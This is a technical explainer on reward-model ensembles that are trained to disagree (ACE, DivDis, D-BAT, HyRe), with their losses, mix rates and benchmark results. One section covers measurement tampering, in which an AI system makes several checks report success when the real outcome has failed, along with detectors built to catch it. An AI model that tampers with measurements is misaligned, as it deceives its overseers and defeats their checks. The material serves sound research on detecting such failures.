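The ACE algorithm produced the *CoinRun* result, and Daniels and colleagues later published the loss for a version that trains classifiers. The developer sets a lower bound on the mix rate, say 10%, and ACE trains the heads to disagree on that share of the target data. The remaining examples don't enter the disagreement loss.

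With two heads and preference pairs, each training step works as follows.

1. For every target pair, compute the probability that head 1 picks the first response and head 2 the second, which is p₁(1 − p₂), and the probability of the reverse, which is (1 − p₁)p₂.
2. Select the k pairs with the highest value of p₁(1 − p₂), and the k pairs with the highest value of (1 − p₁)p₂. With N target pairs and a lower bound of r̄, k is Nr̄/2, rounded down.
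3. Treat the disagreement on each selected pair as if it were a correct label, and train both heads towards it.

The loss on the target data is therefore

$$L_T = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{T_{10}}\big[-\log p_1 - \log(1-p_2)\big] + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{T_{01}}\big[-\log(1-p_1) - \log p_2\big]$$

where T₁₀ and T₀₁ are the two sets of selected pairs. The full formula also gives each set an adjustable weight. By default, ACE raises the bound gradually from zero during training, so the earliest updates use only the strongest disagreements.

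ACE relies on small existing differences between heads, and the length-and-accuracy example shows how it can enlarge them. Suppose both heads start close to a pure length reward, with head 1 placing 5% of its weight on accuracy and head 2 none. If the first answer in a pair is short and correct and the second is long and wrong, p₁(1 − p₂) is 0.14 × 0.88, or about 0.125. If the longer answer is also the accurate one, it is 0.105 in either order. The pairs on which length and accuracy conflict therefore rank highest, although both heads still prefer the long wrong answer. Training then pushes head 1 towards the short correct answer and head 2 further towards the long wrong one.

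That calculation assumes that length and accuracy are the only features. If one head happens to give slightly higher scores for exclamation marks, ACE may enlarge that difference just as readily. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that the heads can learn to disagree about unrelated features as long as they fit the source data.

ACE cannot enlarge differences between reward heads that start out identical. In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) preserve the heads' initial differences by adding the output of a fixed, randomly initialized network to each one. They train as many as 100 heads on preference pairs, which adds only 0.03% to the parameters of a 2-billion-parameter model. They use no disagreement loss and warn that the heads may still converge in some settings, but the same method could help ACE start with more varied heads.

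More heads also mean more patterns of disagreement. Two heads can disagree in two ways, three in six, and five in thirty. With a bound of 10% and a batch of 64 target pairs, dividing the bound evenly among thirty patterns leaves less than one pair for each. Daniels and colleagues offer a variant that pools the patterns and selects the most probable combinations of pair and pattern. This variant also suits data where some patterns are much rarer than others. With two reward heads and randomly ordered pairs, the two patterns are equally common, so an even division works.

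### What each loss does to the correct pair of rewards

Suppose training has succeeded, with one head scoring accuracy and the other scoring length. A good disagreement loss should not change these heads. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that both heads are fully confident and that each target pair appears in both orders.

If accuracy and length conflict on half of the target pairs, d is 0.5 and the mutual information is zero. Knowing which answer is longer reveals nothing about which is more accurate, and DivDis is satisfied. If they conflict on only 10% of pairs, the mutual information is

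$$\ln 2 - H(0.1) = 0.693 - 0.325 \approx 0.37 \text{ nats}$$

DivDis would then penalize the correct heads. They could lower the loss by disagreeing on another 40% of pairs, where the longer answer is more accurate, or by becoming less confident. If every lead shrank to two points, which corresponds to 88% confidence, the mutual information would fall to about 0.11.

At the same mix rate of 10%, D-BAT penalizes the correct heads on the 90% of pairs where they agree. ACE with a bound of 0.1 selects exactly the pairs where the heads conflict, so its loss is zero. With a bound of 0.5, it would have to select five times as many pairs and would train one of the heads towards the wrong answer on four out of five of them.

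| True mix rate | DivDis: mutual information | D-BAT: target pairs penalized | ACE, bound 0.1: selected pairs penalized | ACE, bound 0.5: selected pairs penalized |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 0.37 | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| 25% | 0.13 | 75% | 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Daniels and colleagues prove the general conditions for two hypotheses. The true hypotheses give the DivDis loss its lowest possible value only if their predictions are independent on the target data. This requires a mix rate of

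$$r^* = q_1(1 - q_2) + (1 - q_1)\,q_2$$

where q₁ and q₂ are the shares of target examples that the two hypotheses assign to the first category. With balanced marginals, r* is 0.5. For D-BAT, the mix rate must be 1. For ACE, the lower bound for each pattern of disagreement must not exceed the true frequency of that pattern.

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) analyzed what happens when the mix rate is wrong. The analysis used points on a plane, an initial classifier that had learned the misleading feature, and a version of DivDis that trains one classifier at a time. At a mix rate of 1, D-BAT's second classifier learned the true feature, while DivDis's learned an even blend of the true and misleading features. At a mix rate of 0.5, DivDis's second classifier learned the true feature, while D-BAT's learned the exact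 reverse of the misleading rule. Because that reverse rule gets the labelled points wrong, training can produce it only when the disagreement term outweighs the labels.

These conditions concern only the disagreement term, and training has other constraints. Reward models that only blend length and accuracy can't disagree about a pair where one answer scores higher on both, even if the loss encourages them to. Large networks have many more ways to disagree. The labels and the network's own tendencies therefore may or may not counteract the penalty on the correct heads.

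Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee finding the true hypotheses either, because other functions may reach the same minimum loss. With a bound of 0.1, ACE gives zero loss to any two heads that fit the labels and confidently disagree on the required 10% of target pairs, 5% in each direction. Their disagreement could be about accuracy or about exclamation marks. Daniels and colleagues note that ordinary training on the labels also meets the condition in this weak sense, because it penalizes none of the functions that fit the labels.

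Which mix rate is realistic for rewards? A simple model gives some guidance. If the differences in two rewards across random pairs follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the rewards favour different responses on a share of pairs equal to

$$\frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi}$$

Two rewards conflict on 50% of pairs if they are uncorrelated, 33% if their correlation is 0.5, 20% if it is 0.8, and 10% if it is 0.95. Two rewards that both fit thousands of human choices probably track quality to some degree, so they will often be positively correlated on new responses. Mix rates below 50% should then be common, and both DivDis and D-BAT would push the heads to disagree too much. ACE with a low bound therefore looks like the safest of the three, although a very low bound also trains the heads on fewer informative pairs.

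The bound should be set somewhat below the true mix rate, because the proof covers the target set as a whole and training uses batches. With batches of 64 randomly ordered pairs and a bound of 10%, ACE selects three pairs for each pattern. If the true mix rate is also 10%, 37% of batches will by chance contain fewer than three real conflicts of a given pattern, and the loss will force at least one false disagreement. If the true mix rate is 20%, this happens in only 4% of batches.

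A developer usually won't know the mix rate. Daniels and colleagues suggest training with a range of bounds and measuring the loss on held-out source and target data. The loss should stay roughly level until the bound passes the true mix rate, then rise because there are no more real conflicts for the heads to disagree on. In the example with 88% confidence and a true mix rate of 10%, the correct heads have an ACE loss of 0.51 at a bound of 0.1, 2.51 at 0.2 and 3.71 at 0.5. Real heads adapt to each bound, so the rise may be less sharp. Daniels and colleagues found a very strong signal on synthetic images and a moderate one on photographs, but they call their rule for choosing the cut-off somewhat ad hoc. The method also takes many training runs.

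### Drawing target pairs from the policy

All three methods encourage disagreement only on the target pairs, so the choice of those pairs determines which errors the methods can expose. If the target pairs come from the same source as the labelled ones, the mix rate is close to zero and any forced disagreement makes a head wrong. The best source is the current policy. Generating two responses to each of many prompts takes some computing time but needs no human labels.

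A faulty reward does damage on the responses that the policy writes. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple example in which training lowers the true acceptance rate of responses even though the reward looked accurate on the preference data.

A similar problem arises when a preference dataset covers some kinds of response poorly, because statistical error can then make a bad response look good. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that a single sample of a low-quality response can lead many preference optimization methods to a very poor policy, even when the data cover the good responses well. Response pairs sampled from the policy include the kinds of response it has begun to favour, whether or not the annotators saw them.

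Developers need to replace the target pairs as the policy changes. Early in training, longer answers may still be more accurate, so the two rewards will rarely conflict. Once the policy has learned to pad its answers, many will be longer but no better, which raises the mix rate. A bound that was too high at the start could become safe later, but heads trained only on early responses may not disagree usefully about the padding. Updating two heads on a shared network takes fairly little compute, whereas with D-BAT a developer would have to retrain each later member.

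Best-of-n sampling needs a different selection of target pairs. When n is 1,000, the chosen response typically comes from about the top 0.1% of responses, and a random pair would include one of these only about 0.2% of the time. The target set should therefore contain many high-scoring candidates, paired with one another and with ordinary responses. This selection also changes the mix rate, so an estimate from random pairs would no longer apply.

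Using policy responses also allows a shortcut. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that D-BAT fails when telling source data from target data is easier than learning a new feature. Suppose the labelled responses come from an older model with a recognizable style. A reward model could score longer answers higher in the old style and shorter answers higher in the new style. It would fit every label and contradict the length reward on all target pairs of unequal length, so D-BAT would give it the lowest possible loss even though it had learned nothing about accuracy. DivDis and ACE are vulnerable to similar shortcuts.

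Larger networks will find such cues more easily, and a policy that has moved far from the labelled responses will produce more of them. One precaution is to collect part of the labelled data from the same policy, so that style no longer separates the two sets. Even a modest number of these labels would penalise the shortcut during training, because a reward model that used it would be wrong whenever the longer answer was better.

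## Whether disagreement training finds the intended concept

The tests of DivDis, D-BAT and ACE mostly use classification tasks in which the experimenters know both competing rules. The experimenters provide labelled data on which the rules agree and unlabelled data on which they conflict, then check whether one head has learned the intended rule. In the test closest to reward checking, a classifier must distinguish outcomes that are good from ones that only look good.

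### When a shortcut predicts every label

Waterbirds is a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Lee and colleagues removed every labelled image of a waterbird on land or a landbird on water, so the background alone predicted every label. The unlabelled images still contained all four combinations of bird and background. They made similar changes to CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and MultiNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

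The table gives accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut that each classifier handled worst. A classifier that used only the background would score 0% on this measure in Waterbirds. Random guessing would score 50% on the image tasks and 33% on MultiNLI.

| Intended rule | Shortcut | Ordinary training | DivDis, better head |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Type of bird | Background | 7.0% | 82.4% |
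| Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0% | 85.6% |
| Attractiveness, as labelled | Smiling | 41.1% | 68.5% |
| Relation between sentences | Negation words | 22.8% | 71.5% |

The most important comparison is with a standard ensemble of two independently trained networks, which reached only 34.8% on Waterbirds, and 36.0% when Lee and colleagues used target labels to pick the better network. The labels helped little because neither network had learned much about birds.

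DivDis also needed target labels to pick a head, and these experiments used 16. In a separate comparison on Waterbirds and CelebA, DivDis with four target labels beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128 target labels.

Its results were weaker when the intended feature was hard to learn. In one task, each image combined a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph of an object, and any of the four predicted the label. With four heads, the best accuracy was 99.4% for the digit, 75.1% for the house number, 66.1% for the clothing and 53.4% for the object. Chance was 50% and the upper bound for the object was 68.7%, so the heads had barely learned the object, which was the hardest feature. In a reward model, the hardest feature to learn could well be the accuracy of a response.

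Pagliardini and colleagues found similar gains with D-BAT and also varied the unlabelled data. One task paired a digit with a picture of a car or truck, and ordinary training scored 50.0% because it used only the digit. D-BAT raised this to 73.3% when the unlabelled images also showed cars and trucks, but only to 58.0% when they showed frogs, cats and other objects. On Camelyon17, a tumour dataset from several hospitals, D-BAT raised accuracy from 80.3% to 93.1% with unlabelled images from the test hospital and to 88.8% with images from another one. The gains were larger when the unlabelled data resembled the test data, which supports sampling unlabelled responses from the current policy.

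They also tested whether disagreement signals unfamiliar inputs. They trained ensembles of four networks on five categories of images, then tested them on images from another dataset. The standard ensemble often assigned more than 90% probability to one of the five categories, while most of the D-BAT ensemble's top probabilities were below 70%. Accuracy on familiar images was nearly the same, at 92% and 91.2%. D-BAT had also trained on unlabelled images from five further categories, so the test images were less unfamiliar to it than to the standard ensemble.

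Gains on natural data were often smaller. In a chest X-ray dataset, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain fitted, so a classifier could learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the area under the curve (AUC) only from 0.717 to 0.737.

Disagreement training can also do worse than a simpler method when the labelled data contain counterexamples to the shortcut. JTT gives extra weight to examples that a first model gets wrong. With settings tuned using annotations of the shortcut, it reached 81.1% worst-group accuracy on the ordinary version of CelebA, against 55.0% for DivDis. Without those annotations, JTT fell to 40.6% and DivDis stayed at 55.0%. A developer who already suspects that length is the shortcut, and has some short correct answers in the preference data, might therefore do better by giving those answers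 more weight.

### Five mix rates and six datasets

The theory predicts that each disagreement loss works best at a particular mix rate, the share of target examples on which the two concepts conflict. Daniels and colleagues tested this on six datasets in which the concepts agreed on every labelled example. They set the mix rate to 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and ran each combination with three seeds. They gave each ensemble two heads and scored it by its average accuracy on both concepts, relative to ordinary training.

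The results largely matched the theory. DivDis did best at a mix rate of 50% and D-BAT at 100%. ACE with a bound of 0.1 beat every other method at 10%. With a bound of 0.5, it beat the others at 50% and above but did poorly below that.

The accuracy of ACE 0.1 fell as the mix rate rose, even though its bound remained valid, which complicates the case for a low bound. When two concepts conflict on every target example, a bound of 0.1 trains the heads on only a tenth of those conflicts, which can leave the heads poorly separated.

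D-BAT's median accuracy was low at every mix rate. Daniels and colleagues suggest that in some of the datasets, neither concept was clearly simpler than the other. In that case, the first model learns a blend of the two, and training a second model to disagree with it doesn't isolate either concept.

They also tested ordinary Waterbirds, in which about 5% of the labelled images pair a waterbird with land or a landbird with water. Bird type and background conflict on about half of the target images, which favours DivDis and ACE 0.5.

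| Method | Bird accuracy | Background accuracy | Bird accuracy, worst combination |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| ACE 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

ACE 0.5 was well ahead only on the background. Its lead over DivDis on the worst combination was small compared with the variation between runs (the standard deviation for DivDis was 8.1 points). The background result still matters for reward checking, because a head that has clearly learned the shortcut is easier to recognize and reject.

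The D-BAT figure probably understates how well the method works. Pagliardini and colleagues reported 88.7% for their better model on Waterbirds. Daniels and colleagues used a disagreement weight of 0.15, although they note that weights between 0.0001 and 0.01 worked in the original experiments. When they gave the first model background labels, so that it learned a clean concept, the second model's bird accuracy rose to 89.6%.

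Because these methods are so sensitive, developers need a way to tune them without target labels. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy on held-out source data was a good guide for DivDis, but they tested this on ordinary Waterbirds and CelebA, which contain counterexamples to the correlation. When the concepts were perfectly correlated, Daniels and colleagues found that source loss was useful for tuning D-BAT, uninformative for DivDis and misleading for ACE. For ACE, source loss plus the disagreement loss on held-out target data predicted test accuracy almost perfectly. Reward model developers usually rely on held-out preference accuracy, which corresponds to performance on held-out source data.

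All of these scores require someone to match heads to concepts. Daniels and colleagues did this with test labels, so their comparison shows whether the ensemble contained the intended concept, but not whether a developer could have identified it.

### Telling real successes from apparent ones

Measurement tampering occurs when an AI system makes several measurements indicate success when the desired outcome hasn't happened. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets for testing detectors. Each example has several yes-or-no measurements and a hidden label that records the real outcome.

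The examples fall into two sets. In the trusted set, the measurements always match the outcome, because people understand these cases well enough to rule out tampering. In the untrusted set, some examples have all positive measurements but a bad outcome. Roger and colleagues call these fake positives. They call an example a real positive if its measurements are all positive and its outcome is good. A detector must separate the two without seeing any outcome labels from the untrusted set.

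This resembles the problem of a faulty reward, with the measurements as the proxy reward and the outcome as true quality. On trusted data, "every measurement is positive" and "the outcome is good" give the same answer, just as length and accuracy did in the preference example. They differ on fake positives, which correspond to exploitable outputs.

Daniels and colleagues tested ACE and DivDis on two of the datasets:

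- *Diamond in a Vault* consists of short Python programs. A list starts with an object called a diamond, and the detector must predict whether the diamond is still there at the end. The original training set has 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted programs. Daniels and colleagues used CodeGen-350M, a code model with 350 million parameters.
- *Generated Stories* consists of stories, written by GPT-4, about an AI with a profit target. GPT-4 also judged what three kinds of audit would find and whether the company really had the money. The original training set has 3,825 stories, of which 11% are trusted. Daniels and colleagues used Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters.

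About 10% of the untrusted examples were fake positives, so the mix rate was also about 10%. This suits ACE with a bound of 0.1 but not DivDis, whose loss favors independent predictions. In the original diamond data, half of the untrusted programs pass every check and about 40% keep the diamond. Independent predictions with these shares would disagree on 50% of programs (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4). The correct pair of concepts disagrees on only about 10%, so the DivDis loss penalizes it.

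ACE also used the prior knowledge that fake positives always combine good measurements with a bad outcome. Daniels and colleagues therefore trained the heads to disagree in only that direction, so the head that output "no" when they disagreed was the one that represented the outcome. Competing rewards usually differ in both directions. For example, a reward based on length overrates some answers and underrates others.

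The strongest competing method, probing for evidence of tampering, came from the original benchmark. It trains a small classifier on a network's internal representations to recognize cases where the measurements contradict one another. The two simpler baselines were a classifier trained on trusted data alone and a model's prediction that every measurement would be positive.

The score was AUROC, here the probability that a random real positive ranks above a random fake one. Averaged over eight seeds, the ranking was the same on both datasets:

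1. Probing for evidence of tampering came first, with 0.985 on the diamond programs and 0.961 on the stories.
2. ACE came second. It was within 0.01 of probing on the diamond programs and well above the baselines on the stories.
3. DivDis came third. It also beat the baselines, but it was further behind ACE on the stories than on the programs.

ACE came close to the best method on one dataset without using any measurements from the untrusted set, which is the best evidence so far that disagreement training could help check a reward. Probing needs those measurements, and some of them must conflict. Daniels and colleagues therefore suggest that ACE might be useful against a system so capable that it never leaves traces of a failed attempt.

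They didn't test that case, however. Two of the original four datasets contain no strong evidence left by failed tampering, and the ACE experiment used neither. In one of them, the task is to judge whether a computer program is correct, given its test results. On that dataset, Roger and colleagues found that none of their techniques closed much of the gap between simple baselines and a classifier trained on the true labels. ACE might do better, but the network was also poor at predicting the measurements themselves, which could limit any method.

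The absolute scores are also uncertain. Roger and colleagues reported 0.95 and 0.86 for the same probing method, well below the later 0.985 and 0.961. Daniels and colleagues suspect that differences in initialization and data order explain the gap, and warn against comparing the two sets of results directly. The ranking is more reliable because it comes from one set of experiments.

A high AUROC also doesn't provide a threshold for raising an alarm. The original diamond data contain four real positives for every fake one. If a detector caught 95% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 5% of the real positives, about 83% of its flags would be correct. With 99 real positives for every fake, only about 16% would be correct.

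Untrusted examples were also generally harder than trusted ones, and Daniels and colleagues note that the heads might disagree because of difficulty. Roger and colleagues built the fake positives into fixed datasets instead of training an AI to produce them, so no policy was trained to find cases that would fool both heads.

### The data and the network also matter

The most thorough independent test of DivDis and D-BAT, by Benoit and colleagues, had less encouraging results. Accuracy on the digit-and-vehicle images fell by up to 30 percentage points when the mix rate moved away from each method's best value. Changing the weight on disagreement or adding more hypotheses did not recover the lost accuracy.

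The choice of network mattered almost as much. Among several architectures and pretraining methods tested on Waterbirds and on Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects, replacing the best network with the second best lowered performance by 10 to 20 points. No network was best on both datasets, and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, was a poor predictor of which would work. Scores on a general reward model benchmark may be an equally poor predictor of which base model is best for a diverse ensemble.

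The best network also depended on the unlabelled data. In one experiment, Benoit and colleagues kept the labelled images fixed and trained D-BAT with two different sets of unlabelled images. With the first set, a simple multilayer network reached 89.2% and a ResNet-18, a standard image network, reached 56.7%. With the second, the multilayer network reached 55.4% and the ResNet-18 reached 77.0%. Benoit and colleagues designed the sets to produce this reversal, so it may be rarer in practice. Still, a policy's responses change during training, so a base model that separates the rewards early on may fail to do so later.

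Increasing the number of heads from two to five brought no meaningful improvement in these tests, and DivDis got worse with many more heads. Four heads did beat two on every feature in the task with four-part images, but that task had four strong features for the heads to find. Extra heads are less useful when the intended feature is hard for the network to learn.

Benoit and colleagues also prove that diversity alone guarantees very little. A small example shows why. Suppose there are two unlabelled pairs, and the first response is better in both. Three reward models choose as follows:

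| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Model 1 | First | Second | 1 of 2 |
| Model 2 | Second | First | 1 of 2 |
| Model 3 | Second | Second | 0 of 2 |

The ensemble is diverse because no two models agree on more than one pair, but no model is more accurate than chance. The proof extends this to larger datasets. With n unlabelled examples, 2n − 1 hypotheses can each differ from all the others on at least half of the examples without any of them being more accurate than chance. In practice, the heads learn a useful rule only if the network's tendency to learn certain features leads them to it.

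This is also why heads can disagree about something irrelevant, such as exclamation marks. The benchmarks make that less likely because each was built around a few strong features that the experimenters already knew. Preference data contain far more candidate features, including tone, formatting, hedging and flattery, and nobody has a list of the rules a head ought to learn. Daniels and colleagues suggest borrowing methods that make the network represent source and target data more similarly. This could remove differences in style, but it might also remove the difference that separates the intended reward from the shortcut.

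### When more diversity hurts

Even when heads disagree about something relevant, encouraging disagreement can make their combined predictions worse. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 ensembles of image classifiers with four losses that could encourage or discourage diversity. Encouraging diversity improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, it harmed 61% and had no statistically significant effect on another 29%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 71.5% with standard training to 70.2% with strong encouragement of diversity.

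The explanation starts from an identity for the loss of an ensemble that averages its members' predictions:

$$L_{\text{ensemble}} = \overline{L}_{\text{members}} - \text{diversity}$$

Extra diversity helps only if it exceeds the increase in the members' average loss. Suppose four classifiers each give the correct answer a probability of 99%, for an ensemble loss of 0.01. If one of them drops to 50%, diversity rises by 0.04, but the average member loss rises by 0.17, so the ensemble loss grows to 0.14. Large networks are often confident and correct, and Abe and colleagues found that most of the predictions that became more diverse would have been right anyway.

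They encouraged diversity on the labelled training data, whereas DivDis, D-BAT and ACE use separate unlabelled data on which the members may all be wrong. The result therefore doesn't refute those methods, but it shows the harm of forcing members to disagree where they should agree. A loss whose assumed mix rate is too high also forces such disagreement.

The result may also not carry over to reward ensembles because they usually average their members' raw scores. Abe and colleagues averaged probabilities, and say their explanation doesn't necessarily apply to averaging the raw scores behind them. When raw scores are averaged, one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. In their experiments, large ensembles that predicted a number instead of a category could benefit from more diversity for the same reason. But Abe and colleagues also cite concurrent work in which one of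 the four losses led to degenerate solutions even on tasks that involve predicting a number.

Contested labels add another complication. In *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision*, Cui, Huang and Abeynayake (2026) studied four datasets whose annotators often disagree about whether a text is abusive, hateful, misogynistic or offensive. They trained classifiers, froze them, then learned how many to combine and how much weight to give each. One term in the loss could encourage or suppress disagreement among the chosen classifiers.

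Neither setting was consistently better. The table shows the cross-entropy between the ensemble's predictions and the annotators' votes, where lower is better. The three columns after the dataset give a method of fitting the weights and the result in each setting.

| Dataset | How the loss treats the classifiers | Disagreement encouraged | Disagreement suppressed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Arabic misogyny | Scores each one separately | 0.572 | 0.601 |
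| Abuse in dialogue | Scores each one separately | 0.294 | 0.231 |
| Offensive posts | Scores their average | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Brexit hate speech | Scores their average | 0.662 | 0.374 |
| Brexit hate speech | Scores one drawn at random | 0.347 | 0.449 |

Cui and colleagues conclude that encouraging disagreement helps when annotators hold different but coherent views, and that suppressing it helps when the differences come from an unbalanced or sparsely labelled dataset. This is plausible, but it cannot fully explain the Brexit results, where the better setting changed with how the loss treated the classifiers even though the annotators and texts were the same in both rows. The Brexit test set had only 168 posts, with about ten negative labels for every positive one.

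The classifiers were frozen, so the diversity term could only select among existing disagreements, whereas DivDis, D-BAT and ACE train heads to create new ones. A reward ensemble trained on contested preferences would face both problems. Its heads might separate two plausible rewards, or they might exaggerate differences that came from a few careless votes.

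## Choosing between reward hypotheses with a few labels

When training produces one head that scores accuracy and another that scores length, the original labels can't distinguish them because both heads fit those labels. A few new labels from the setting where the reward model will be used may be enough to choose between them. DivDis uses the new labels to pick one head and discards the rest. Hypothesis Reweighting (HyRe) keeps every head and gives more weight to those that make fewer mistakes on them.

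### Picking one head

DivDis measures each head's accuracy on the new labels and keeps the most accurate one. Lee and colleagues usually label the examples on which the heads disagree most. A single such label was enough to find the better of two heads on images that pair a digit with a vehicle. Random examples also work, and people can label them in advance, but many won't show which head is better. If two rewards conflict on 10% of pairs, five random pairs will contain no conflict 59% of the time.

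A developer can sometimes choose a head without new labels by checking what each one responds to. On one digit-and-vehicle image, two heads made the same prediction, but a heat map showed that one relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. A developer who knew that the label was meant to depend on the vehicle could pick the right head. This check would be harder for a reward model that scores length, because length isn't located in any particular words.

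Picking one head becomes risky when there are many. If one head is right on 95% of pairs and nine others are right on 85%, the best head has a 60% chance of getting ten labelled pairs all right, and each of the others has a 20% chance. On average, nearly two of the nine worse heads will get all ten right.

### Weighting heads by their mistakes

HyRe comes from a later paper with the same first author as DivDis. It starts with equal weights and changes them according to each head's total loss on the new labels:

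$$w_k = \frac{e^{-L_k}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}}$$

For preference pairs, L_k is the number of pairs that head k gets wrong, so each extra mistake divides a head's weight by about 2.7 relative to the others. The final reward is the weighted average of the heads' scores.

The example below has three heads and five labelled pairs. The second column lists how much higher each head scores the response the annotator chose than the other response, and a negative number counts as a mistake. The accuracy head strongly disagrees with the fifth label because the annotator clicked the wrong answer. The last two columns show the results if L_k were the cross-entropy, the negative log-likelihood that Bradley–Terry training minimizes.

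| Head scores | Leads on the five pairs | Mistakes | HyRe weight | Cross-entropy | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 4, 4, 4, 4, −6 | 1 | 67% | 6.08 | 10% |
| Length | 2, −2, −2, 2, 2 | 2 | 24% | 4.63 | 43% |
| Use of lists | −1, −1, 1, −1, 1 | 3 | 9% | 4.57 | 46% |

With cross-entropy, one misclick adds more to the accuracy head's loss than three mistakes add to the low-confidence list head's. A single label can have this effect because its cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, whereas an error count rises by only one per mistake.

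The weights matter when the heads conflict. If a short correct answer leads a long wrong one by 3 points on the accuracy head but trails by 3 on the length head and by 1 on the list head, equal weights put the correct answer 0.3 points behind. HyRe's weights put it 1.2 points ahead, and the cross-entropy weights put it 1.5 points behind.

Lee and colleagues compared two losses, the number of mistakes and cross-entropy, on three parts of RewardBench. With ten labels, counting mistakes gave 71.3% accuracy on DoNotAnswer, a set of requests that a model should refuse, while cross-entropy gave 62.3%. Counting mistakes was also two to three points better on the other two parts. With only one label, cross-entropy did as well or better on all three. Counting mistakes cannot distinguish between heads that got that one pair right, but cross-entropy can because it also uses their confidence.

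The formula is an instance of generalized Bayesian updating. *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, 2013) shows that a prior can be updated coherently with a loss function in place of a likelihood. Lee and colleagues call their formula the unique coherent update, but the theory doesn't determine how much weight to give the loss. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) stresses that this weight has to be calibrated against the prior. HyRe's default weight is equivalent to an ordinary Bayesian update that assumes each label has a 27% chance of contradicting the correct head. This cautious assumption keeps a few labels from eliminating a good head.

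Lee and colleagues tested other reweighting strengths by dividing the loss by a temperature. At a temperature of 0.01, almost all the weight goes to the head or heads with the fewest mistakes, and average accuracy stayed at 92.9% when the number of labels increased from one to twenty. At the default temperature of 1, the same increase raised accuracy from 92.7% to 93.7%. This supports keeping many heads when labels are scarce.

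### Variety from random functions

HyRe's heads vary because each includes a fixed random network, called a prior network, so HyRe needs no unlabelled data to make them differ. Training adjusts the rest of each head until the total score fits the labels, but the prior network still influences the score where there are no labels.

A simplified version of the length-and-accuracy example shows why this works. The chosen answer leads by two points on both features in every training pair. Let each head multiply accuracy and length by two weights, which the fixed part sets at random before training:

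| | Fixed weights (accuracy, length) | Change learned in training | Final weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.9, −0.4 | +0.25, +0.25 | 1.15, −0.15 |
| Head 2 | −0.5, 0.8 | +0.35, +0.35 | −0.15, 1.15 |

Accuracy and length always rise together in the labelled pairs, so training changes both weights by the same amount and doesn't change the random difference between them. After training, both heads score every chosen answer two points above the rejected one. On a short correct answer paired with a long wrong one, head 1 favours the correct answer by 2.6 points and head 2 favours the wrong one by 2.6. Random starting weights could have the same effect in this simple case, but they are usually small, whereas a developer can make the fixed part as large as needed.

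Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) introduced the technique in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* to make agents explore unfamiliar situations. They proved that, for linear models with normally distributed noise, training such an ensemble on noisy copies of the data gives exact samples from the Bayesian posterior. The proof does not cover neural networks, but there is some experimental support for using the technique with them. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) found prior functions crucial for improving on ordinary ensembles at predicting several outcomes jointly.

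The heads add little computation because all 100 share one small trainable network and one small fixed network on top of the main model.

The scale of the fixed prior networks needs tuning. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, used prior networks in a model that scores each step of a solution to a visual reasoning problem. When they used the model to pick the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy over four benchmarks was 55.2% with a prior scale of 0.1, 56.5% with 10 and 56.1% with 50. The prior has to be large enough to keep the heads different from one another, but not so large that it outweighs what they have learned.

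Lee and colleagues prefer random priors to losses that push heads apart. In their early experiments, such losses could outweigh the labels and produce varied but inaccurate heads, though they give no figures for this comparison. With random priors, however, nothing steers the heads towards rules that somebody might intend, or towards disagreeing on the responses that a policy writes.

### Results on reward benchmarks

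Lee and colleagues added 100 heads to existing reward models, trained them on a general preference dataset and tested them on RewardBench. The table shows overall accuracy.

| | Gemma, 2B | Gemma 2, 2B | Llama 3.1, 8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original reward model | 84.5 | 88.4 | 94.0 |
| 100 heads, equal weights | 84.5 | 87.1 | 94.0 |
| HyRe, 1 label per distribution | 85.3 | 86.5 | 94.3 |
| HyRe, 5 labels | 86.4 | 88.5 | 94.7 |
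| HyRe, 10 labels | 87.2 | 89.7 | 95.0 |
| Best single head, chosen on the test set | 88.6 | 91.8 | 96.4 |
| Best weights, chosen on the test set | 90.0 | 93.1 | 97.2 |

Ten labels per distribution improved all three models by between 1.0 and 2.7 points over the original. RewardBench contains 27 datasets, each with its own labels and weights, so the method used about 270 labels in total, while the original models used none of them. A deployed system would also have to know which distribution a new prompt belongs to.

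The gains were also uneven. On the Chat-Hard section, which tests subtle differences between answers, the Gemma 2 model's score fell from 77.2% to 74.7% even with ten labels. Its improvement came mainly from ordinary chat and reasoning.

HyRe also did better than other ways of combining the same kind of ensemble. In a separate comparison, a majority vote reached 83.7% and optimizing the weights directly reached 84.5% with 40 labels. HyRe reached 85.7% with five labels and 87.7% with 40.

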